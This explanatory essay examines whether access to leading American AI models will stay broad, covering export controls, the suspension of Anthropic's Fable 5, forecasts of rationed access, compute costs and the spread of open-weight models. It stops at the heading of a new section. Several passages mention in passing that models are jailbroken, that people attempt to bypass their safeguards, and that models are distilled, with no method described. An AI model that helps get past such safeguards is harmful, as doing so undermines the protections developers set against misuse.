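# Will access to leading American AI models stay widespread?

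## What access to a frontier model is, and how it can be reduced

A frontier model is one of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models at a given time. The frontier models of 2026 are general-purpose, so the same model can write software, answer questions, analyse documents and carry out long tasks for a user. Three American companies make the leading ones. OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google makes Gemini.

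Until early 2026, almost anyone with a payment card in a supported country could buy access to the best American AI models on nearly the same terms as a large American corporation. That access is now in doubt, partly because the companies are short of computing power. Some of their newest models can also find and exploit software flaws well enough to be useful to criminals, and both the companies and the US government have held models back for that reason. American developers also want to stop competitors from training cheaper models on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation, and the countermeasures can affect ordinary customers too. Most countries have no frontier model of their own, so whether access stays widespread will largely determine which AI their firms and public services can use.

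### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A trained model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training has adjusted. Anyone with the file and enough suitable chips can run the model. American developers keep the weights of their frontier models on servers that they or their cloud partners control. Users send text over the internet to a data centre, where the model runs and returns an answer. Developers measure this traffic in tokens, which are short fragments of text.

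The customer of a hosted model therefore never possesses it, and the developer can alter it or switch it off after the sale. Both happened to Anthropic's Fable 5 within three weeks in the summer of 2026. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which the company had released three days before. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with an additional classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that the new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often than before. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus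 4.8.

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights. A copy on the user's own machines keeps working whatever the developer, or the developer's government, decides later. The developer can stop publishing new versions, but it can't recall copies that people already have. Leaks are irreversible for the same reason. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. Users of an open-weight model must supply the chips to run it, and they get no improvements unless the developer publishes new weights.

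### Routes to a model

Most people use a frontier model through a consumer app such as ChatGPT or Claude.ai, usually free or on a monthly subscription with a cap on use. Programmers and companies more often use the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model, and pay by the token. The API gives them much more freedom than an app does to write the instructions, set the volume of use and build software around the model. In *Cut Off*, an essay of May 2026, the policy writer Anton Leicht expects many users to end up with "fundamentally limited product layers" and no clean API access. That would be a real loss even if they could all still use a chatbot.

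Companies can also buy access to models through cloud platforms. Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry all resell Claude, and a company that already runs its systems on one of them may prefer to buy there. Cloud access can lag behind access through the developer. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic reopened its own services first and promised to restore access on the three platforms "as quickly as possible".

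Many people use a model through a product that another firm has built on it, and have no dealings with the developer. Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian IT company, agreed to provide Anthropic's Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and to build Claude-powered products for clients in finance, healthcare and the public sector. If the model behind such a product becomes unavailable, the client's staff lose access to the model too.

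A trusted-access programme gives vetted users capabilities that the developer withholds from the public. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations secure their own systems with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 other organisations. Such programmes usually use the other access routes. Glasswing partners reached Mythos Preview through the API or a cloud platform, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) announced the Amazon version on the day the project began.

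The remaining route is to hold one's own copy of the weights. For the American frontier models this route is closed to customers.

### The norm up to early 2026

Developers controlled access mainly by country. OpenAI lists 188 places where it supports its API and states that it keeps no separate public list of unsupported places. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea are among the countries missing from the list, which is otherwise very broad and includes Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen. OpenAI keeps another list for ChatGPT, so the app and the API can in principle be available in different places. A new model typically went on sale in all supported places at about the same time and at the same listed price.

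There were exceptions. When Anthropic extended Claude.ai to 95 countries in 2023, some months after its launch, VentureBeat noticed that Canada was not among them. The exclusions later grew stricter. Companies from unsupported countries had been buying access through subsidiaries elsewhere, so in September 2025 Anthropic barred any firm more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those countries, wherever the firm operates. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites the risks of distillation and of Chinese law compelling those owners to share data or help intelligence services. The old arrangement still held for everyone else, and as late as May 2026 Leicht wrote of "de facto unlimited access".

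### GPT-2, an early exception

OpenAI had taken a different approach seven years earlier, releasing a model in stages. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator in four sizes, and published only the smallest, with 124 million parameters. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) says the company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others by email or mass-produce abuse on social media. OpenAI published the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Before releasing each larger model, it looked at what people had done with the smaller ones. MIT Technology Review reported that the procedure got its name, staged release, only in May; some researchers thought the policy a sensible precaution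 and others a publicity stunt.

Four outside research groups got the larger models early, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. One, at Cornell University, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and the small difference between the top two made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. By then OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It had also learned that withholding a model delays others only briefly, because by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 on their own.

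Sources disagree about how far GPT-2's staged release is a precedent for 2026. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, argues that the limits on Mythos Preview were more the consolidation of a practice that began with GPT-2 than a break from it. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, calls the same release a departure from how companies had handled proprietary frontier models. Carvão's view seems more accurate, because GPT-2's staged release ended with the weights permanently available to everyone, whereas Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and nobody outside the company was ever going to receive a copy of the model.

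### Five measures of access

"Access" covers several things that can change independently, and much of the disagreement about whether it is shrinking comes from people looking at different ones. It is useful to distinguish five of them.

1. Who may use the model. The limit can be a country list, an ownership rule, a nationality rule like the one in the June order, or an invitation. It can loosen too: Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

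2. How long they wait. OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June 2026 to a small group of partners, at the US government's request, as OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains. The public got them on 9 July, a wait of 13 days. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework under which, according to O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, the government can vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release. How much a month matters depends on how soon the next model arrives.

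3. Which version they get. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went to the public; Mythos 5 has fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Two customers can thus both have "the latest model" and be able to do quite different things with it.

4. How much they may use, and at what price. Take a job in which a model reads two million tokens and writes 200,000. At the listed prices it costs $16 on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship of the summer, and $75 on Mythos Preview. On GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, it costs $30, going by the rates in Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*. Subscribers mostly feel this limit as a weekly allowance.

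5. How easily someone can revoke the access. A hosted model can vanish in an afternoon, as Fable 5 did. Published weights stay. A contract with a notice period would fall somewhere between, though a contract with the developer does not bind the US government.

Access can also come with other conditions, such as data retention. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to bypass the safeguards, and it admits that this puts it at a real disadvantage with customers. A hospital or a bank might find this retention harder to accept than a higher price.

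The return of Fable 5 shows that access can be fully restored by one measure and still be limited by others. On 1 July the model went from being available to no one to being available worldwide, as it had been at launch, so a count of countries would have shown a full restoration. But this version was more restrictive than the one Anthropic had launched on 9 June, and a programmer could find that debugging requests kept going to Opus 4.8. The amount of use was limited too. On most subscription plans, Fable 5 could take up no more than half of the weekly allowance, and Anthropic planned to charge for all use of it from 8 July. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported that the company postponed this change after a backlash from users.

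### Timeline, April to December 2026

- 7 April: Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and offers it only to Project Glasswing participants.
- May: Leicht describes a similarly limited release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber under its Daybreak initiative.
- 2 June: President Trump signs an executive order on the vetting of advanced AI models before release.
- 2 June: Anthropic widens access to Mythos Preview, as RUSI notes.
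- 9 June: Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners.
- 12 June: The Commerce Department orders Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and Anthropic disables them for all customers.
- 26 June: The US government approves the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations.
- 26 June: OpenAI opens a limited preview of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.
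- 30 June: The US government lifts the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.
- 1 July: Fable 5 returns to users worldwide.
- 8 July: Anthropic extends subscribers' access to Fable 5 until 12 July.
- 9 July: OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 generally available, the date given in *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*.
- 20 July: Anthropic includes Fable 5 in its Max and Team Premium plans at 50% of usage limits, according to Willison (2026), in *Claude make Fable 5 permanent*.
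- 3 September: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations, with paying users to follow within days, according to Axios.
- 6 October: Anthropic opens an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access for security professionals.
- 30 November: Anthropic pauses the general release of new advanced models, as reported by Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
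- 3 December: Anthropic's existing models remain available, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

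## The view that access will become scarce and selective

In "Cut Off", published on 13 May 2026, Leicht says he thinks that security limits, the cost of running the models and the US government's own interests will all work against abundant access. His evidence at the time was mainly two limited releases, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and he argues that neither was a one-off. He disputes the belief that competition will soon make tokens abundant, so that the advantage will go to whoever uses them best. He finds this belief especially common in middle powers, countries with real economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier model of their own.

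### Three pressures

The security argument starts with misuse. A developer that finds its new model could help with cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons gives it first to organisations that can use the time to fix their weak points, then to customers it trusts not to commit crimes. The general public may have to wait until the model is no longer among the best. Leicht expects the US government to make this voluntary practice mandatory, partly because officials may doubt that companies can keep dangerous capabilities away from criminals and hostile states. He suggests the government may also have a less public-spirited motive, since an intelligence agency that hoards unpatched software flaws for its own use would want to know which of them a new model is about to expose.

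Such limits already extend beyond hacking. *Against Comparative Advantage*, a June 2026 post by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, shares much of Leicht's outlook and notes that OpenAI also restricted GPT-Rosalind, its life sciences model.

Copying is also part of the security argument. Leicht estimates that followers such as China's DeepSeek trail the frontier by six to nine months, and they owe part of their success to distillation. If others can copy a model that fast, its developer has only those months to earn back what it spent. Leicht therefore expects stricter identity checks and less generous default access, whether or not the government asks for them. Anthropic has already cracked down on educational accounts and demanded more verification from research organisations and start-ups, according to *Against Comparative Advantage*.

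The next argument is about cost. Serving one more customer with a frontier model takes chips that could have served somebody else. Office software, a common comparison among people who worry about dependence on American AI, is different because Microsoft could sell one more licence at almost no cost, so it had every reason to sell to everyone. Prices for a given level of AI capability do fall quickly, but Leicht says the best model available at any time has been getting more expensive. If chips stay scarce, American firms might become "buyers of first resort", an idea he takes from the GAIN Act, a proposal to give Americans first refusal on American chips. Otherwise, access would go to the highest bidder, and he doubts that this would be a European company.

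The research group Forethought is more hopeful that customers have leverage, because the more a country uses frontier AI, the more AI companies lose by cutting it off. That seems right when chips are plentiful, but during a shortage, a company that loses its German customers can sell much of the same capacity to Americans who were waiting for it.

The third pressure Leicht describes is political. Once officials have a formal say over who gets a model, he expects them to use it to win concessions on unrelated matters. In a June interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, he gave the example of a British-American technology deal that ran into trouble after Washington brought food safety standards into the talks. Washington has already used access to models as a diplomatic favour. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese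 government on a trip there that selected Japanese banks would get Mythos.

These pressures strengthen one another. A vetting scheme that a company sets up to keep out hackers also gives officials a way to admit some countries and exclude others. When chips are scarce, a company can exclude customers without leaving capacity idle. A company that fears copying has commercial reasons to accept checks that the government wants. Leicht (2026) points out in *The Moonshot* that restriction also weakens the alternatives. Competitors follow the frontier partly by using the leading models and observing what they can do, so losing access would make it harder to follow even if they never distilled anything.

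### The predicted queue

Leicht expects access to new models to work like a queue. US security agencies would see each model first, and might delay it or use it themselves, for defence or attack, before handing it back. Trusted defenders would come next, mostly American firms and perhaps a few foreign ones. They may deal with cyber risks quickly, but biological risks, or risks from AI agents acting on their own, might take a few weeks longer. Firms that have passed strict identity checks and satisfied American security concerns would follow. A few months after development, the model would reach everyone else through chatbots, coding tools and the products of start-ups big enough to afford lobbyists, though most of these users would still lack the tokens to make good use of it. Access would become unrestricted only when the next generation of models was already in the queue.

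"Cut Off" describes a milder outcome than its title suggests. People with the lowest priority still get the model, but late and with restrictions, and by the time the restrictions end, others have a better model.

Some users quickly gained priority access to leading American models. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) records that the US government and its agencies had access to Mythos, as did the Glasswing partners. By July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that Washington was also choosing which NATO allies could use the models with the strongest cyber capabilities. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that he had expected allies to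 have another year to prepare.

The public has gained access sooner than he predicted. GPT-5.6 went on general sale after a short preview, eight weeks before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The government may have seen GPT-6 by then, but the forecast is hard to check from outside because its first stage of access is secret. Mythos Preview fits the forecast better, because the public got only the more restricted Fable 5, two months later.

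Leicht himself called the shutdown of Fable 5 a "red herring" as evidence of unequal access, because Americans had lost the model too. In the same interview he separated access into three kinds, for ordinary commercial customers, Glasswing partners, and governments. This refines the argument of "Cut Off", which had put all of these users in a single queue. He thinks foreigners can reasonably ask for commercial access on the same terms as Americans, because if a developer sells a model to every American firm with little vetting, the security concerns can't be very serious.

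Leicht has, however, become more pessimistic about the risk of a complete cut-off. In *Import Imperatives*, written in February, Leicht (2026) argued that a country that buys its AI abroad could see suppliers raise prices, restrict supply as an oil cartel does, or stop it altogether. He regarded stopping it as a "nuclear option" because it would wreck the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business. That same month, Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, urged middle powers to compete at adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, which presupposes that they can get it. By mid-June, Leicht wrote that Washington had cut off its allies without seriously considering the effect on them, and that no ally could truly rely on American frontier AI. He still preferred access deals to an allied frontier project, which he estimated would cost roughly $500 billion.

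### Export-grade intelligence

Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026, last updated in September) reaches a similar conclusion but barely mentions a chip shortage. It predicts broad access to American AI below the frontier and selective access at the top. Countries would get different versions of the same hosted systems, with different delays, monitoring and guarantees. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into tiers, but the new arrangement would grade the capabilities themselves, and Washington or the provider could withdraw them.

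The argument for scarce and selective access draws on the history of export controls. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and machine tools to the Soviet bloc because trade could alter the military balance. They loosened these controls sharply around the end of the Cold War, and selling technology widely made American firms bigger and other economies more reliant on American systems. China's rise has revived the worry about military balance, since releasing a frontier capability worldwide may strengthen an equal competitor. But selling less advanced technology widely still brings the same benefits, so the essay predicts that Washington will keep encouraging those sales and control only the most advanced technology.

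A weak point in this account is Washington's power over private companies, which the essay concedes is indirect and incomplete. The essay's figures suggest that little of this power comes from spending. The Pentagon has awarded four AI companies contracts of up to $200 million each, or $800 million in total, while American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion of private investment in 2025. The power must come mainly from the law and from the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the government, as when OpenAI limited its preview of GPT-5.6 although no formal prohibition required it to.

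The essay's precedent is arms exports, where the United States has sometimes kept its most advanced weapons for itself and sold its allies highly capable alternatives under tighter control. *Against Comparative Advantage* makes a similar comparison with the F-35 fighter programme, in which a country's access depends on its political alignment and investment. If access to AI worked this way, Japan, the United Kingdom, Australia and some European states would bargain for better models, shorter delays and protection against sudden withdrawal. Other partners would get more limited versions, with closer monitoring and less notice if Washington changed its policy.

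Chicago Policy Review acknowledges that the analogy fails in one respect, because a fighter aircraft is largely fixed once it arrives, whereas Washington and the provider can keep changing a hosted model or withdraw it. This difference supports the thesis, since it gives Washington continuing power over the buyer. But the difference may be smaller than it looks. Modern aircraft need software updates and spare parts, and the essay elsewhere compares future AI companies to Lockheed Martin precisely because control continues after delivery.

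Other differences between arms and AI count against the thesis. An arms maker sells to a limited number of governments and is used to asking permission to export. AI companies fund their data centres with money from a huge number of ordinary customers and from investors who expect many more, so a rule that shrinks the market also leaves less money for the next model. Fighter aircraft also have no equivalent of open-weight models, which anyone can download. If those models stay close behind the frontier, an ally that gets a poor export version can use one of them instead. The essay accepts much of this, and says that American leverage will last only if the capability gap stays large and allies find the terms credible enough to stay.

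### Would one pressure be enough?

If chips were plentiful and the US government wanted nothing from its allies, fear of misuse and copying would be the only remaining reason to restrict access. Developers would still hold back the most dangerous capabilities and check customers' identities. But they would want to sell everything else to anyone who passed the checks, and a bank in Milan should pass about as easily as one in Ohio. Access would be selective for the most dangerous capabilities and widespread for the rest, which is roughly how Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are already split.

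A shortage of chips alone would make access scarce, but only price would determine who got it. A large Swiss drug company would outbid a small Texan one. Buyers would lose out because they were foreign only if somebody gave American buyers priority, which would probably require government intervention.

The wish for political leverage is, by itself, the weakest reason to expect restricted access. Without a security reason, officials would struggle to justify a say over commercial software, and companies with idle chips would lobby hard to keep their customers. An administration could still try to use its export-control powers, but even the June order rested on a cybersecurity concern. In Leicht's own account, the government gains its role through security and later uses it for other purposes.

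A weak version of the forecast could therefore hold with either security concerns or scarcity alone. The strong version, in which most foreign firms get access months after American ones, requires security checks and either a lasting shortage or a government that uses the checks for other purposes. The export-grade thesis requires security concerns, a willing government and a lasting gap between American models and the rest. It would hold up better than Leicht's forecast if the chip shortage ended, but worse if open-weight models caught up. Because the outcome depends on so many conditions, a single forecast may be too ambitious. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) instead offers middle powers four scenarios.

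### Does anyone need the best model?

Leicht's alarm depends on the claim that competition forces users to have the best AI available. If last year's model is good enough, waiting for this year's is only an inconvenience, and falling prices will solve any remaining access problems. "Cut Off" mostly assumes the claim, while *Import Imperatives* argues for it. According to that paper, firms with weaker AI will lose to rivals with stronger AI, much as high-frequency traders lose to competitors whose connections are microseconds faster. Governments without good AI may be overwhelmed by AI-written filings and legal challenges, and a country whose AI is worse than its attackers' can't defend itself properly. Leicht admits that all of this is uncertain and says only that the odds are decent.

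High-frequency trading is an extreme case, and most businesses don't compete on margins nearly that thin. The security argument is stronger. A defender has to match its attackers, but if the forecast rationing works, ordinary criminals would also be among the last to get the leading models. They would have to rely on open-weight models and whatever they could steal or jailbreak, so a slightly older model might be good enough for defence. That doesn't apply to hostile states with their own frontier models, which are a major concern for defence ministries.

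When 80,000 Hours pressed him on this point, Leicht conceded that a few months' head start in research may hardly matter if a new product takes 24 months to come off the production line. He did not expect dependence to be catastrophic in the near term. But he worries that the advantage will compound. Once AI speeds up both research and manufacturing, a country that is always a few months ahead can test its products sooner and use the results in the next round. Other countries might still get richer, but they would have less and less power to refuse what the leading country wanted.

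*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the narrower claim that countries need frontier AI only where relative capability matters, which means national security and markets where a small lead grows quickly. This is easier to defend, and enough to make the forecast important to armed forces, security firms and some software companies. A hospital that wants AI to summarise its notes can probably wait for access to frontier models.

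The economist Cristina Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, ridicules the idea that frontier models are "core to all value" and that Europe must offer inducements to get them. Her main target is Leicht's later post, "Alliance Engine". By her account, Leicht, previously a sceptic, concedes there that Europe's hopes for industrial AI have some basis, because Europe has the data and the engineering skill. But he still regards a frontier model of its own as what Europe lacks, so his premise about the best models is unchanged.

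## The view that access will stay broad

The opposite forecast is that foreign and small customers will keep buying much the same models as large American firms, at much the same time. Some supporters think developers need revenue too badly to turn customers away. Others think the techniques have spread too far for anyone to contain, or that the US government benefits too much from the worldwide use of American technology to restrict it. Each of these reasons could hold without the others, and they imply different kinds of access.

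### Developers need the revenue

Frontier developers commit to most of their computing power years before they know who will use it. Anthropic is the best-documented case because its filings for a stock market listing disclose its finances. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that by early November 2026 the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. That equals about thirteen years of sales at its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion.

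The payments stretch over roughly two decades, but much of the money is due soon. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by an investment research firm, puts the bill for the twelve months after September at $69.8 billion, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, and its sales are still growing fast. But it can't sustain contracts of this size for long without far more paid use. Backing out would also be hard. In September, when the commitments totaled $518 billion, Dina (2026) reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic largely could not cancel them.

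OpenAI is under similar pressure. Its 2025 accounts, made public by the press, show revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. When costs are fixed like this, an idle chip costs nearly as much as a busy one, so a developer with spare capacity gains from almost any customer.

Many of those customers are abroad. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report on the IPO filing. The foreign share of consumer use is much higher. Anthropic put it at nearly 80% in September 2025, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. The revenue share may have changed since 2025, because revenue in the first half of 2026 was fourteen times that of a year earlier, going by the figures in Rijo's *Anthropic files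 for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (2026). If the share is still a third, foreign customers paid Anthropic roughly $5.7 billion in the third quarter, when it made an operating loss of $567 million.

Competition makes it harder for Anthropic to sell to fewer people at higher prices, as a monopolist might, because its customers can leave. *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese report by 龙 based on Reuters' copy of the prospectus, says most of its large customers have no long-term contract and may cut their spending at any time. Companies often use Anthropic and OpenAI side by side, Sacra says, and move work to whichever has the better model that month. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, shifted much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with a legal product. OpenAI has been cutting prices aggressively, and Anthropic estimates that its price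 cuts cost it about $600 million of revenue between the second and third quarters.

If Anthropic withheld a new model from Europe, a bank in Frankfurt would buy a similar one from OpenAI or Google. Anthropic would lose the sale, and Europe would have the capability anyway. Each developer therefore has a reason to hold back only if the others do. The cloud companies want the sales too. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, which kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Enforcing its own rules also costs Anthropic revenue. It estimates that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms brought in 5–7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

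Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a blogger's close reading of the filing, concluded that Anthropic would slow its frontier work only as part of an industry-wide effort. About a month later, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models without waiting for its rivals, which counts against the commercial argument. Anthropic is unusually free to act against its immediate commercial interest because it is a public benefit corporation. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), it must weigh its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects. But it still sells its existing models, so the pause will cost it little until a competitor releases something clearly better. If Anthropic keeps the pause in place after that, the commercial argument will look much weaker.

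Competition also can't help customers when a government rule binds every American seller at once. Anthropic has warned investors that future US rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China, require it to add technical access controls and limit how it deploys its models, all of which would shrink its market (summarised in Zhou, 2026, *The China Clause*).

Relying on this argument is riskiest for small customers. According to Sacra, some 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months account for 74% of Anthropic's revenue, and about 40 million smaller customers account for the other 26%. The average is roughly $2.2 million for each large customer and $230 for each small one. Anthropic wants both groups when it has spare chips. In the third quarter it had none, and it spent $5.0 billion on short-term compute, which costs significantly more than capacity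 ordered years ahead. Anthropic lists this spending and a $2.0 billion charge for matching donations as main reasons it went from an operating profit to a loss. At these compute prices, a subscriber who uses the model heavily may cost more than he pays. Anthropic can lower his weekly allowance instead of excluding him.

### Restrictions may buy only months

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are computer scientists who expect AI to change the world at the speed of other large technologies. Their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet. In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation called STABL. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) sets out its premises. The three expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly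 capable models "to continue to be widely available", so they look for ways to reduce risk beyond aligning the models and stopping their spread. They want resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand misuse and disruption, to become central to policy, and call it the most neglected defence.

There are good reasons to expect capabilities to spread. The main techniques for training and running frontier models are well understood, and a competitor can guess much of a developer's plans from the jobs it advertises and the kinds of data it pays contractors to collect. Once one company shows that something is possible, others know what to work toward. For example, DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem before answering, in early 2025, a few months after OpenAI had introduced the approach.

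Some progress needs no large training run. Engineers can adjust an existing model with a little extra training, or let it compute for longer on each problem. They can also improve its scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and lets it work in repeated steps. With a better scaffold, an open-weight model that someone downloaded last year may become better at hacking this year, even if nobody publishes another open-weight model.

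Earlier restrictions have done little to slow the developers behind the leading labs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already hide most of their models' reasoning traces, and Anthropic refuses Chinese customers, yet the best open-weight models still trail by only months. If restrictions delay competitors by only that long, the best use of the time is to give defenders wide access to the new model, so that they can repair their systems before attackers have something similar. The threat from a cyberattack depends on how good the attacker's model is in absolute terms, so the existence of a better model elsewhere does not protect a hospital with an unpatched server.

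Anthropic's *2028* (2026) explains the short gap differently. It argues that Chinese developers have the talent but not the chips, and that they keep up by smuggling American chips, using others in data centres abroad, and distilling American models. It cites an analysis which found that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. The paper says that if Washington and its allies closed these channels, they might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. It adds that Chinese companies seem to be moving away from open weights and keeping their best models to themselves. Evidence since then for that last claim is mixed at best, because in July the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters.

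The disagreement affects what to expect from tighter enforcement. If Chinese developers depend mainly on leaked chips and copied outputs, it should widen the gap. If they depend mainly on their own skill and widely known techniques, they may respond by innovating more, and the gap may widen only slightly. Both explanations are probably partly right, and nobody has yet seen what happens when the controls work well.

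This view is also closer to Leicht's than it first appears. A delay of a few months is too short to keep a dangerous capability from criminals permanently, but it is about as long as the delay Leicht fears for foreign firms. The two views differ mainly over how much harm such a delay would do. Kapoor and colleagues hold that the speed at which AI transforms society depends more on human and organisational change than on progress in capabilities. If they are right, a short wait would do little harm to most companies.

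But they forecast access to capable AI in general. If a German manufacturer lost access to Claude and downloaded Kimi K3, the forecast would still be correct. Such substitution is already common enough that companies build businesses on it. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on an earlier Kimi model, and the American firm Fireworks offers Kimi K3 from servers in the United States, as Sacra notes. The argument is a good deal of help in judging whether advanced AI will spread, but very little help to somebody who has built a product on Claude and wants to know whether Claude will be available next year.

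### Washington wants the world to use American AI

The US government has its own reasons to keep American AI on sale abroad. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created the American AI Exports Program. The Commerce Department invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, data centres, models, security measures and applications for uses such as healthcare or farming. Each group names the countries it wants to sell to. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, loan guarantees and diplomatic help, though the sellers must still obey export controls.

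The order bundles these products because customers who buy them together will find it hard to switch. A ministry that has put American chips in its data centre and built its software around an American model would find it expensive to change to Huawei. If many countries make that choice early, fewer will be left for Chinese suppliers.

Anthropic relies on the same idea in its two scenarios for 2028. In the first, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones. When an American company makes a leap like Mythos Preview, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030. The world economy runs on American AI, while Chinese companies sell only to a small group of autocracies. The lead makes the United States a more attractive partner. Having more partners expands the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules, which helps sustain the lead.

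In the second scenario, Chinese models are a few months behind American ones and cheaper. Huawei and Alibaba have built data centres around the world, especially in poorer countries, using older Chinese chips. China can spare those chips because it meets demand at home partly with American chips that its companies have bought, smuggled or used remotely. The Chinese models are good enough for many buyers, and Beijing gains influence over the markets that depend on them.

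To reach the first scenario, Anthropic recommends tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against distillation, and the promotion of American AI exports. The export recommendation is an argument for broad access, since a country that Washington turns away is likely to buy from Huawei. Anthropic would profit from all three policies, and it says little about how they might conflict. Distillers open thousands of fraudulent accounts, so a company trying to catch them must also inspect honest customers. More inspection makes its product less attractive compared with a model that anyone can download.

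The government has acted on both halves of this programme. On 15 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule tightening controls on remote access to advanced American chips and servers. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the rule, also describes the United States as "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology" for legitimate commercial purposes. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The rule addresses a gap that Anthropic had complained about in May. Alibaba and ByteDance were reportedly training their flagship models on American chips in Southeast Asia, which the controls did not prevent because the law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to close the gap in January,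 by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

The November rule covers chips and servers rather than access to Claude or GPT, but it offers a test of the diffusion argument. If Chinese open-weight models still trail by only a few months after a year or two of serious enforcement, Anthropic's explanation for the narrow gap will be hard to maintain.

The strength of the strategic argument depends on how Washington regards the foreign customer's country. It favours allies, and perhaps countries that might otherwise buy from China, but it does nothing for a company in Singapore with a Chinese parent. Even for allies, it gives more reason to expect that they will use American technology than that the technology will be the best available. Japan could run its whole economy on American AI and still receive each new model half a year late, which would fit the export-grade arrangement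 that Chicago Policy Review predicts. A government can also act against its own long-term interest when it has a more urgent worry, as Washington did with the June order before lifting it.

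## The view that access should be limited on purpose

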